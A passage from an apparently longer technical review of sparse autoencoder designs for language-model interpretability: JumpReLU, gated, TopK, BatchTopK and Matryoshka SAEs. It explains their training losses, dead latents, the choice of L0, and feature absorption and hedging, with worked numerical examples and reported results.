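For the single latent above, being active now adds λ to the loss whatever the latent's value, so the best active value is the correct one. Leaving the latent off adds a², the squared error from omitting the feature. The latent should therefore be active when a² is greater than λ. With λ = 0.25, features stronger than 0.5 are reconstructed at full strength and weaker ones are set to zero.

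The difficulty is that moving θ slightly leaves the loss on a typical token exactly the same. But across many tokens, a small move turns the latent on or off for a few of them, so the average loss does change smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out the gradient of this average and estimated it with straight-through estimation. In this technique, the network computes its output with the true step function, while training uses an invented slope in place of the step's zero gradient. For the threshold of latent i, the resulting pseudo-gradient on one token is

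$$g_i(x) = \frac{I_i(x) - \lambda}{\varepsilon}\, K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat x)$$

Here π_i(x) is the encoder's reading, d_i is the latent's decoder direction, and ε is the width of a narrow window around the threshold. K is 1 for readings inside the window and 0 for all others, so only readings near the threshold count. Averaged over these readings, I_i measures how much reconstruction error would rise if the latent were off, while λ is the penalty that turning it off would remove. If λ is larger than the average of I_i, g_i is negative on average and training raises the threshold; if λ is smaller, training lowers it. In the one-latent example, I_i averages θ² at the threshold, so θ settles where θ² = λ, at 0.5.

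If ε is very small, the window contains too few tokens and gives noisy estimates, but if ε is large, the window includes tokens that aren't really borderline. The team used 0.001, after scaling the activations to a standard size. The count gives a training signal only to the thresholds, so the rest of the SAE is trained purely to reconstruct. There is then no pressure to shrink latent values, and the gated SAE's auxiliary loss is unnecessary.

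JumpReLU's main advance over ProLU is an explanation of why its substitute gradients work. Taggart had found ProLU's substitute gradients by experiment and looked for a justification afterwards. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proved that averaging JumpReLU's substitute gradients over a batch gives a standard statistical estimate of the gradient they wanted.

### JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents each at nine sites across three layers of Gemma 2 9B, using 8 billion tokens. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs raised the model's prediction loss less than gated SAEs did. They matched TopK SAEs and were often slightly better. They also took less compute to train than either of the other two. Five raters judged 405 latents and found the three kinds similarly interpretable, and automated scores from Google's Gemini Flash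 differed only slightly. The researchers called JumpReLU a "mild improvement" and noted that they had reported results for only one model.

JumpReLU was worse than the gated SAE in one respect. Like TopK, it had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be less interpretable. These frequently active latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most 78 latents, but 78 of them would supply at least eight of the active latents on an average token.

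A random sample of latents will almost always miss the very frequent ones. The 405 ratings covered 135 JumpReLU latents, and the expected number of very frequent latents among those is less than 0.1. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, later warned that averages over randomly chosen latents can mislead for this reason, and tried weighting the scores by how often each latent is active. The similar ratings for the three designs are therefore weak evidence about the latents that differed most between them.

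JumpReLU's better reconstructions may even depend on these very frequent latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised the possibility that gated SAEs were already close to the best trade-off possible without such latents, in which case removing them from JumpReLU would move its curve back towards the gated one. If so, part of the gain in fidelity came from making the latents less interpretable, much as it had with Anthropic's tanh penalty. The comparison on Gemma 2 9B could not settle this.

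### The same encoder, trained differently

With shared weights, the gated encoder is a JumpReLU encoder. The gated paper includes a proof, which needs only one latent. Take the decoder offset as zero and write ρ for the positive number that links the two paths, so that w_mag = ρ w_gate. The gate opens when

$$w_{gate} \cdot x + b_{gate} > 0$$

Multiplying by ρ and adding b_mag to both sides gives

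$$w_{mag} \cdot x + b_{mag} > b_{mag} - \rho\, b_{gate}$$

The left side is the reading z of the magnitude path. The latent therefore passes z through when z is positive and above a threshold θ = b_mag − ρ b_gate, and is zero otherwise. In the earlier example, with ρ = 1, a gate offset of −0.5 and a magnitude offset of zero, θ is 0.5. (If θ is zero or negative, the gate has no effect and the latent is an ordinary ReLU.)

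The two designs can thus compute the same functions, so counting them as separate architectures overstates how much changed between them. The comparison on Gemma 2 9B was between two ways of training one encoder. When the gated paper came out, Gao described gating in the online discussion as a way to learn the JumpReLU threshold.

JumpReLU built on the gated SAE. It kept the separation between detecting whether a latent is active and measuring how strongly, replaced a three-term loss with a simpler one, and preserved the gains in reconstruction. But it had more latents that activate very frequently, so it did not fully meet Lakatos's requirement that a new version keep the successes of the old. Taggart also arrived at a threshold independently, and the activation function predates all of this work, so the ideas developed less neatly than the order of the papers suggests.

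Later users also treated the encoder and its training as separate choices. DeepMind adopted JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, its open collection of SAEs. The training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) combines the JumpReLU encoder with a tanh penalty, a type the company had set aside a year earlier. It also applies the straight-through gradient to every parameter instead of only the thresholds. Anthropic said it had not tested all of these decisions extensively.

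## What changed when the number of active latents was fixed in advance?

Gated and JumpReLU SAEs control sparsity indirectly. Researchers choose a penalty λ, train the SAE, and find out afterwards how many latents are active on an average token (the L0). To reach a particular L0, they usually have to train several SAEs and keep the closest one. In June 2024, between the gated and JumpReLU papers, a team at OpenAI proposed TopK, a design in which researchers choose the number of active latents before training.

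### Keeping the k largest readings

Gao and colleagues took the idea from the k-sparse autoencoder, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had introduced in 2013. The encoder computes a reading for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error alone:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec})\big), \qquad L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

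Like JumpReLU's loss, this one has no term that shrinks the active latents. Gao and colleagues point out that the TopK encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder that resets its threshold for each token so that exactly k latents pass. If the readings are 5, 4, 3 and 0.1 and k is 2, any threshold between 3 and 4 lets through the same two latents as TopK.

On GPT-2 Small, TopK reconstructed activations about as well as gated SAEs at the same L0 and did better than them on the language model's prediction loss. Its lead over the ordinary SAE grew with dictionary size. Gao and colleagues also used short word patterns to predict when each latent would be active. The patterns caught more than 1.5 times as many activations for TopK latents as for ordinary ones, with only slightly more false positives. The researchers took this as evidence that TopK removes weak, spurious activations.

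A TopK SAE works best at the k used in training. If a user raises k afterwards, the error falls a little further and then rises substantially. Training on two losses at once, one for k and a lightly weighted one for 4k, removes this problem but makes reconstruction at k slightly worse.

The team's largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure. Gao and colleagues thought this figure overstated the SAE's quality, because replacing activations with zeros damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred to measure how much training compute a language model would need to predict text equally well. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with 10% of its compute.

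### Why latents die and how to revive them

Another problem with large dictionaries was that many of their latents stopped activating. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. They cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

In an ordinary SAE, a latent dies when its reading is negative on every token. The ReLU then has zero output and zero slope, so training has no gradient to revive the latent. TopK makes this more likely, because even a positive reading produces no gradient unless it is among the k largest. Researchers had earlier reset dead latents during training (resampling) or given them a substitute gradient (a ghost gradient).

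Gao and colleagues relied on two remedies. The first was to start each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and let the two diverge during training. If the two directions began unrelated, a latent would respond to one pattern and add a different one to the reconstruction, which would usually increase the error.

The second remedy is an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents something to learn. The SAE first reconstructs the activation as usual, which leaves an error e = x − x̂. The auxiliary loss then selects the dead latents with the largest readings, typically 512 of them, and measures how well they reconstruct this error:

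$$L_{aux} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

Here ê is the reconstruction from the dead latents alone. Suppose the active latents reconstruct (3, 1) as (3, 0), leaving an error of (0, 1). Training then turns a dead latent that already points roughly upwards further towards (0, 1), and its activation on such tokens grows until it is large enough for normal selection. Gao and colleagues give this loss a weight of about 1/32, and it adds about 10% to the computation needed for training.

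Up to 90% of latents died in a 2-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-2 Small without either remedy, while only 7% were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4 with both. The two SAEs differ in both model and size, so comparing them does not measure how much the remedies reduced dead latents in either one.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) provides a closer comparison, using SAEs with 9,216 latents trained on embeddings from Google's Gemini, each a vector that represents a whole text. The auxiliary loss reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 with k at 64, and from 1,296 to 184 with k at 128.

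*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 80% to 88% of latents were dead in TopK SAEs trained without the auxiliary loss on Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents. The paper's own design, which changes the penalty, left 39% to 55% dead but reconstructed activations much less well. At an L0 of about 128, its explained variance was 0.47, against 0.66 for TopK. Most researchers use TopK with the auxiliary loss, and these results do not show how the new design compares with that version.

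*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) points out that if the auxiliary loss is computed with a ReLU, dead latents with negative pre-activations still output zero and get no gradient. The paper replaces that ReLU with a version that lets a small negative signal through.

A low count of dead latents shows that the SAE is using its whole dictionary. It provides little evidence about the recovery premise, because the auxiliary loss trains revived latents to fit the remaining reconstruction error, whether or not that error contains a feature.

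### Sharing the limit across a batch

TopK uses k latents on every token, regardless of how much the token's activation contains. Gao and colleagues listed this as a likely weakness and suggested fixing only the average number per token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) did so by applying the limit to a whole batch. For n tokens, the encoder keeps the n × k largest latent values in the batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

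Suppose a batch contains two tokens with readings (5, 4, 3, 0.1) and (2, 0.2, 0.1, 0), and k is 2. If the four latents have perpendicular directions and would together reconstruct each activation perfectly, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded readings.

| Design | Kept on first token | Kept on second token | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 5, 4 | 2, 0.2 | 9.02 |
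| BatchTopK | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 0.06 |

TopK discards the 3 on the first token, which alone adds 9 to the error, and keeps an almost useless 0.2 on the second. BatchTopK also keeps four readings, but it chooses the four largest across both tokens.

With this rule, the latents active on one token depend on which other tokens happen to be in the batch. That would be awkward for anyone who wants to interpret a single sentence, so Bussmann and colleagues replace the rule with a fixed threshold after training:

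$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) \mid z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

The threshold for a trained BatchTopK SAE is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. In the example, the smallest activation kept is 2. If two other batches gave 1.6 and 1.2, the threshold would be 1.6, and the two tokens would still have three active latents and one active latent, respectively. A trained BatchTopK SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold.

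Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer each of GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 and 64. On both models, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and raised the language model's prediction loss less. On GPT-2 Small, it also beat JumpReLU on both measures. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every k, but it raised the prediction loss less only at k = 16. JumpReLU raised it less at 32 and 64.

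One BatchTopK SAE activated only one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the start-of-text marker, whose activation contains little information. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the latents, but expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the designs are so similar.

Later comparisons found little difference between BatchTopK and JumpReLU at low L0. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that the two scored almost identically on artificial data with known features when about 20 to 25 latents were active. The practical advantage of BatchTopK, which TopK shares, is that its L0 cannot drift from the target the way JumpReLU's can. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a test in which noise added to the readings pushed a JumpReLU SAE's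 L0 as low as 122 when the target was 256.

Comparing readings across tokens gives more of the batch's active latents to tokens with long activations, because a reading grows with the activation's length as well as with how closely it matches the latent's direction. But many language models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer processes them, so the original length is largely irrelevant. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B that could learn to ignore most of this length. Reconstruction stayed the same, but accuracy at classifying text from the single best latent rose from 67% to 81%. The change also helped under ordinary TopK, by 5 to 7 points, so sharing the limit across a batch is only part of the cause.

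Other researchers have extended the shared limit or made it more flexible. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) selects latents jointly across several layers, using transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. *SoftSAE* (2026) trains a small network to predict a suitable k for each input. Both methods still require researchers to choose roughly how many latents should be active.

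### What happens when k is too small

Most papers on SAE variants avoid choosing a value of L0 by comparing designs at several values, as if the choice were a matter of taste. Gao and colleagues had already warned that a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity could not be the final goal, because an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using one latent for each possible direction, and reveal nothing about the model.

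Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who also built SynthSAEBench, argue in *Sparse but Wrong* (2026) that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE trained below it learns the wrong directions, even at ordinary widths. BatchTopK made this easy to test because it let them set L0 exactly, including to fractional values.

The simplest example has two perpendicular features, each with strength 1 when present. The first appears alone on 40% of tokens, both appear together on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. An average of 1.2 features are present per token, but the SAE can use only one latent per token. If its first latent matches the first feature exactly, the SAE perfectly reconstructs tokens where that feature appears alone, but misses the second feature whenever both appear. Each miss gives a squared error of 1, so the average over all tokens is 0.4.

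Now tilt that latent so that it combines the features in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4. The error on tokens with only the first feature rises from 0 to 0.308, but the error on tokens with both falls from 1 to 0.077. The average is

$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154$$

The mixed latent has less than half the error of the correct one, so training will prefer it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved a more general version for any number of perpendicular features. Start from the correct dictionary and tilt latent i by a small amount ε towards feature j. Call A the event that latent i is active and feature j is present, but j's own latent has missed selection. At ε = 0, the slope of the expected error is

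$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}\big[m_i m_j \mid A\big]$$

where m_i and m_j are the strengths of the two features. On all other tokens, the tilt changes the error only in proportion to ε², which is negligible for a small tilt. The slope is negative whenever A can happen, and it can happen whenever some token has more than k features. The correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum, and training will move away from it wherever it starts.

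The proof requires only that features sometimes appear together, but in experiments with five features, the mixing depended on correlation. The other features' latents gained a positive component of one feature when it tended to appear with them, and a negative component when it tended to be absent when the others were present. Nothing mixed when there was no correlation. The difference may arise because the proof leaves out the constant offsets that SAEs normally have, which can supply the average of whatever is missing.

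A larger experiment had 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. SAEs trained with an L0 (the number of active latents) of 11 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, but the squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a hand-built SAE with the correct dictionary and the same L0. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features but still got many of them right. Training that began with too many active latents and gradually reduced them to 11 found the correct features. Training that began with too few never fully recovered.

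The activations in these experiments were constructed as sparse sums of single directions, so the format premise was true. The recovery premise held at an L0 of 11 and failed at 5. The standard plot of error against L0 could not have revealed this failure, because the wrong dictionary scores better on it than the correct one. A researcher who tested the correct dictionary at an L0 of 5 would therefore have had reason to reject it.

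### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows how many features are present on a typical token of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions should be less perpendicular to one another. They therefore average the size of the cosine similarity over all pairs of the h decoder directions:

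$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

Two latents that match separate perpendicular features have a similarity of zero. If each also has a component of 0.3 along a third feature, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the 50-feature experiment, the average similarity between latents was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and a small Llama model. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, the average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200 but was nearly flat above that, with no distinct lowest point. At layer 12, it was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU, and they estimate the right value for that layer at around 200 to 250. As a separate check, they used small sets of latents to classify text in more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked near the L0 below which the similarity began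 to rise.

Most of the openly available SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, as did the SAEs in some of the comparisons used to rank designs. For example, Bussmann and colleagues had compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU at layer 12 of the same Gemma model, with an L0 of 16 to 64. Their dictionaries had 16,384 latents, and a smaller dictionary should have a lower ideal L0 because it can represent fewer of the features present. Even so, they probably compared the designs in the range where an SAE can lower its error by mixing features.

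The diagnostic is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge. A low score also doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a random dictionary would also get a low score. The classification results are therefore important support for the suggested values. The researchers also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

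There may be no single correct L0 for all latents. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents in Gemma-2-2b seemed to have become cleaner while others had become more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that different latents need different thresholds, which JumpReLU can learn but BatchTopK cannot. This would help explain why JumpReLU SAEs did much better on the classification tasks at high L0. JumpReLU's L0 is harder to set, but this was an advantage in the 50-feature experiment, where L0 settled close to the correct value of 11 across a wide range of penalties.

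## Did Matryoshka SAEs stop large dictionaries from splitting and absorbing features?

Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs differ in how they choose which latents are active. In all three, as the dictionary grows, general latents increasingly split into narrower ones or stop activating on some of the inputs they should cover. In 2024, Noa Nabeshima and a separate team (Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda) independently designed the Matryoshka SAE to prevent this, and gave it the same name.

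### What a larger dictionary adds

When researchers train a wider SAE on the same activations, several specific latents often replace one general latent, which is called feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, they found three instead, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Some splits do little harm. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Both are easy to identify, and together they cover the letter. Finer splits do more harm. If every female name has its own latent, the active latents no longer show that the model treats "Lily" and "Sue" as the same kind of word.

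Only some of the extra latents in a larger SAE come from splitting features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. On GPT-2 Small, latents unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error, so they carried information it had missed. Latents that closely resembled existing ones tended to increase the error, because the SAE then counted the same information twice.

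Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller SAEs. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with one active at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours a "blue square" latent over separate latents for "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, which split a latent for "Einstein" into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that widening the dictionary is unlikely to produce one correct list of features, and advised researchers to choose a width that suits the task.

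### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general latent remains and looks intact. Suppose every token starting with S has a feature in direction p, and the token "snake" also has a feature in direction c, where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors. Most S tokens then have the activation p, and "snake" has p + c.

A correct dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both are active on "snake", so L0 is 2. But a latent that points along p + c can reconstruct "snake" perfectly by itself, so the general latent can stay off for this token, which reduces L0 to 1. The general latent then represents "starts with S, except snake".

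Chanin and colleagues proved that an L1 penalty pushes an SAE towards this solution. They let a number δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The general latent has encoder direction p − δc and decoder direction p, while the specific latent has encoder direction c and decoder direction c + δp. On "snake" the two latents take the values 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

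The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the latent values sum to 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at full absorption (δ = 1). In the proof, the specific latent's decoder column can grow longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, full absorption reduces the sum from 2 to about 1.41 instead of 1, so the penalty is still lower with absorption.

The general latent's decoder direction is exactly p throughout. Anyone who compared it with the true feature's direction would find a perfect match and could easily miss that the latent doesn't fire on some inputs where the feature is present. The format premise is true in this example, but the recovery premise fails because one latent has the right direction with the wrong activations, and the other has a mixed direction.

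SAEs trained on artificial data behaved as the proof predicts. With four independent features, the SAE learned all four correctly. When a specific feature could appear only alongside a general one, absorption occurred. When the general feature's strength varied, absorption was partial, and the general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when the specific feature was present.

### The first-letter experiments

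Spelling is a convenient test for real language models because researchers know the first letter of every word. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the activation at the word being spelled (here, "dog"). For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly, and compared it with the best-matching latent in DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs. No SAE did as well as the probes.

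One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short". A latent that responds to variants of the word "short" activated instead. It was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off affected the model's spelling answer far more than switching off any other latent, but this effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from it. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the SAE had stored in the "short" latent.

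To measure how often this happens, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly while all the main latents for the letter were off. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if one other latent pointed slightly in the probe's direction and clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe got right.

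Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of openly available ones. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more absorption. It also appeared in both ordinary and TopK SAEs trained on Llama 3.2 1B, so a better activation function had not removed it. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because the measure misses cases where the general latent still fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed feature.

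### The nested loss

A narrow SAE has no spare latent for "snake", so it has more reason to keep a complete latent for "starts with S". A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, tries to keep this advantage inside a wide dictionary. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, write the loss as a sum over these groups, which they call prefixes:

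$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i\Big) \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

M is the list of prefix sizes, f_i(x) is the value of latent i, d_i is its decoder direction, and L_aux is the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. If M contains only the full width, this is the loss of an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK SAE.

In the "snake" example, let the first prefix contain only the general latent and the second contain both.

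| On the token "snake" | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error of the general latent alone | 1 | 2 |

Without absorption, the general latent supplies p and leaves only c unexplained. With absorption, it is off and leaves all of p + c unexplained. Under an ordinary loss, the error is the same in both cases, so training favors absorption because it uses fewer active latents. The nested loss adds an extra 1 for absorption but doesn't rule it out. When the total number of active latents is fixed, absorption frees one for use on another token, and training still produces absorption if that use reduces the nested loss by more than 1.

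Nabeshima's post *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a version that draws new prefix lengths at random for every batch. Nabeshima tested it on a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had one that correlated at 0.98 with the original female-words latent. The nearest latent in an ordinary SAE of that size fired only on variants of "she".

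### Results on Gemma and on board games

For their main test, Bussmann and colleagues used fixed prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents and used BatchTopK to select the active ones. They trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared the results with six other designs. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK. One latent was enough to identify each first letter, compared with an average of three for BatchTopK. Explained variance fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer.

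The team's first post, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (2024), reports a similar drop in absorption at another layer, from about 0.29 to 0.03.

First-letter absorption is a better test than reconstruction error because no SAE is trained on it, and a different group devised it before Matryoshka SAEs existed. But it covers only one narrow kind of feature. It also counts only cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all, so the fall to 0.05 doesn't rule out weaker forms of absorption.

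The loss of explained variance was predictable. Nabeshima pointed out that absorption is an efficient way to lower L0, since it represents a general and a specific feature with one active latent instead of two. Any method that prevents absorption should therefore have slightly lower fidelity at a given L0. Earlier variants had competed to improve this tradeoff, while Matryoshka SAEs accepted a slightly worse one to do better on another measure, though the model's own prediction loss barely increased at higher L0. Researchers had started to change their criteria for what counted as a solution.

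The advantage on first letters did not carry over to models trained only on board games, where researchers know which board properties an SAE should find. Bussmann and colleagues report in an appendix that Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs at an L0 up to 150 and slightly worse above it. They suggest that an L0 that high is too high for a chess model with only 512 dimensions, and they gave more weight to Gemma as the more realistic case. Another possible reason is that facts such as which piece stands on a square do not form much of a hierarchy, which would leave little absorption to prevent.

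### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

The nested loss relies on a narrow SAE learning general features cleanly. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow SAEs often fail to do this. When an SAE has too few latents and one of two correlated features has no latent of its own, the SAE mixes part of that feature into the other feature's latent.

This happens largely for the same reason as when L0 is too low, which is that a mixed latent leaves less error than a correct one. Here, though, the SAE has no latent for the second feature, whereas with a low L0 it has one that it cannot activate. For example, if an SAE has a single latent, the general feature p might appear alone on 30% of tokens and with c on 10%, with neither on the rest. Turning the latent about 17 degrees from p towards c then lowers the average error from 0.1 to its minimum of 0.070. The first prefix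 can therefore do better than the error of 1 in the "snake" table. The same loss that discourages absorption also rewards adding some "snake" to the latent for "starts with S".

A stronger L1 penalty does not stop a latent for a general feature from also picking up a more specific one. The specific feature occurs only when the general one does, so including it never makes the latent fire more often. Adding a second latent solved the problem when the two features were merely correlated, but led to absorption when one implied the other.

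To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, those parts should disappear. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones and subtracted their movement along random directions. In one example, they added a single latent, which came to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

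On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the dictionary grew but was still above zero at 65,536. The comparison with random directions may exaggerate hedging, because activations vary more in some directions than others, and old and new latents could both move along the high-variance directions without any hedging. That explanation fits less easily with how steeply hedging fell as the dictionary grew.

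### Does curing absorption make hedging worse?

Chanin and colleagues claim that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their early prefixes are in effect narrow SAEs. The smallest prefix in the main Gemma experiment had 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was strong.

Nabeshima's experiments on artificial data already showed signs of this. The general latents included small amounts of their specific features, even when training used every possible prefix. A commenter on the post trained an ordinary SAE with a single latent on similar data and got the same mixture. Nabeshima replied that the mixture might not be a mistake. If a general feature usually appears with one of two specific ones, the activations form clusters, and a latent meaning "one of these clusters" would point partly towards the specific features. Whether the mixture is a mistake depends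 on what a general latent should represent, and neither of them had a settled view.

In a more direct test, Chanin and colleagues multiplied the loss of the inner prefix by a weight β and trained on artificial data with one general and three specific features. Absorption adds a negative amount of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, and hedging adds a positive amount, so the two might cancel. At β = 0, which gives an ordinary SAE, absorption occurred. When only the inner loss shaped the general latent, hedging occurred. At β = 0.25, the SAE learned the features almost perfectly.

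The three specific features in that test were equally common. When the researchers gave them probabilities of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest feature and slight hedging of the most common.

They then trained ten SAEs per setting on Gemma 2 2B, each with five prefixes, and gave each prefix a fixed fraction of the next larger prefix's weight. A fraction of about 0.75 beat both the ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka SAE on feature splitting, on classifying text from a few latents, and on a test of removing one concept without disturbing others. Absorption stayed low. Higher fractions did better on a related test of removing unwanted concepts, for reasons they could not explain. According to Shi and colleagues, a later audit advised against using either removal test.

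Absorption and hedging therefore do trade off, but not one for one, since an intermediate weight can reduce both. This also counts as a successful prediction of the kind Lakatos asked for, because the trade-off implied that a weight between the extremes would do best, and on several measures it did.

For language models, the claim that Matryoshka SAEs hedge more is still an inference. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging directly in ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs, but not in Matryoshka ones. Bussmann and colleagues found that the decoder directions of Matryoshka SAEs overlapped less than those of other designs, and read this as a sign that latents shared less information. But replacing absorption with hedging would also lower the overlap, so this result doesn't settle the question. In the "snake" example, full absorption gives the general and specific latents a cosine similarity of 0.71, while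 the hedged latent has a similarity of only 0.29 with c.

### Where the order comes from

The order of latents in a Matryoshka SAE looks like a hierarchy of concepts, from general to specific. Researchers choose the sizes and weights of the groups, and Bussmann and colleagues describe the structure as "imposed". Their results also changed with the number of groups. Using three groups instead of five improved prediction loss but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but worsened prediction loss and interpretability.

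The loss gives the early places to the latents that remove the most squared error, which may not be the general ones. The commenter on Nabeshima's post gave an example in which a general feature has strength 2 and appears on 30% of tokens, while a specific feature has strength 10 and appears on 15%. Leaving out the general feature adds 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the average squared error, while leaving out the specific one adds 0.15 × 10² = 15. The SAE would probably learn the specific feature first and merge the general one into it. *HiPACE* (2026), a later analysis of absorption, likewise notes that the usual argument for why the first latent matches the general feature needs an extra assumption about the data or the training.

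Latents can be ranked by importance even without nesting. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the importance of latents in ordinary SAEs follows a power law, with a few latents contributing far more than the rest. But this ranking doesn't show which features imply which others. The nested order may also be unstable. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same features in different training runs or at different levels of sparsity.

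Testing SAEs on data without any hierarchy would help show what nesting imposes. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with 3,200 unrelated, equally common directions, in which a Matryoshka SAE recovered 0.03% of them and TopK recovered 99.9%. However, BatchTopK, which has no nesting, recovered only three directions, so the nested loss may not have caused the Matryoshka SAE's poor result.

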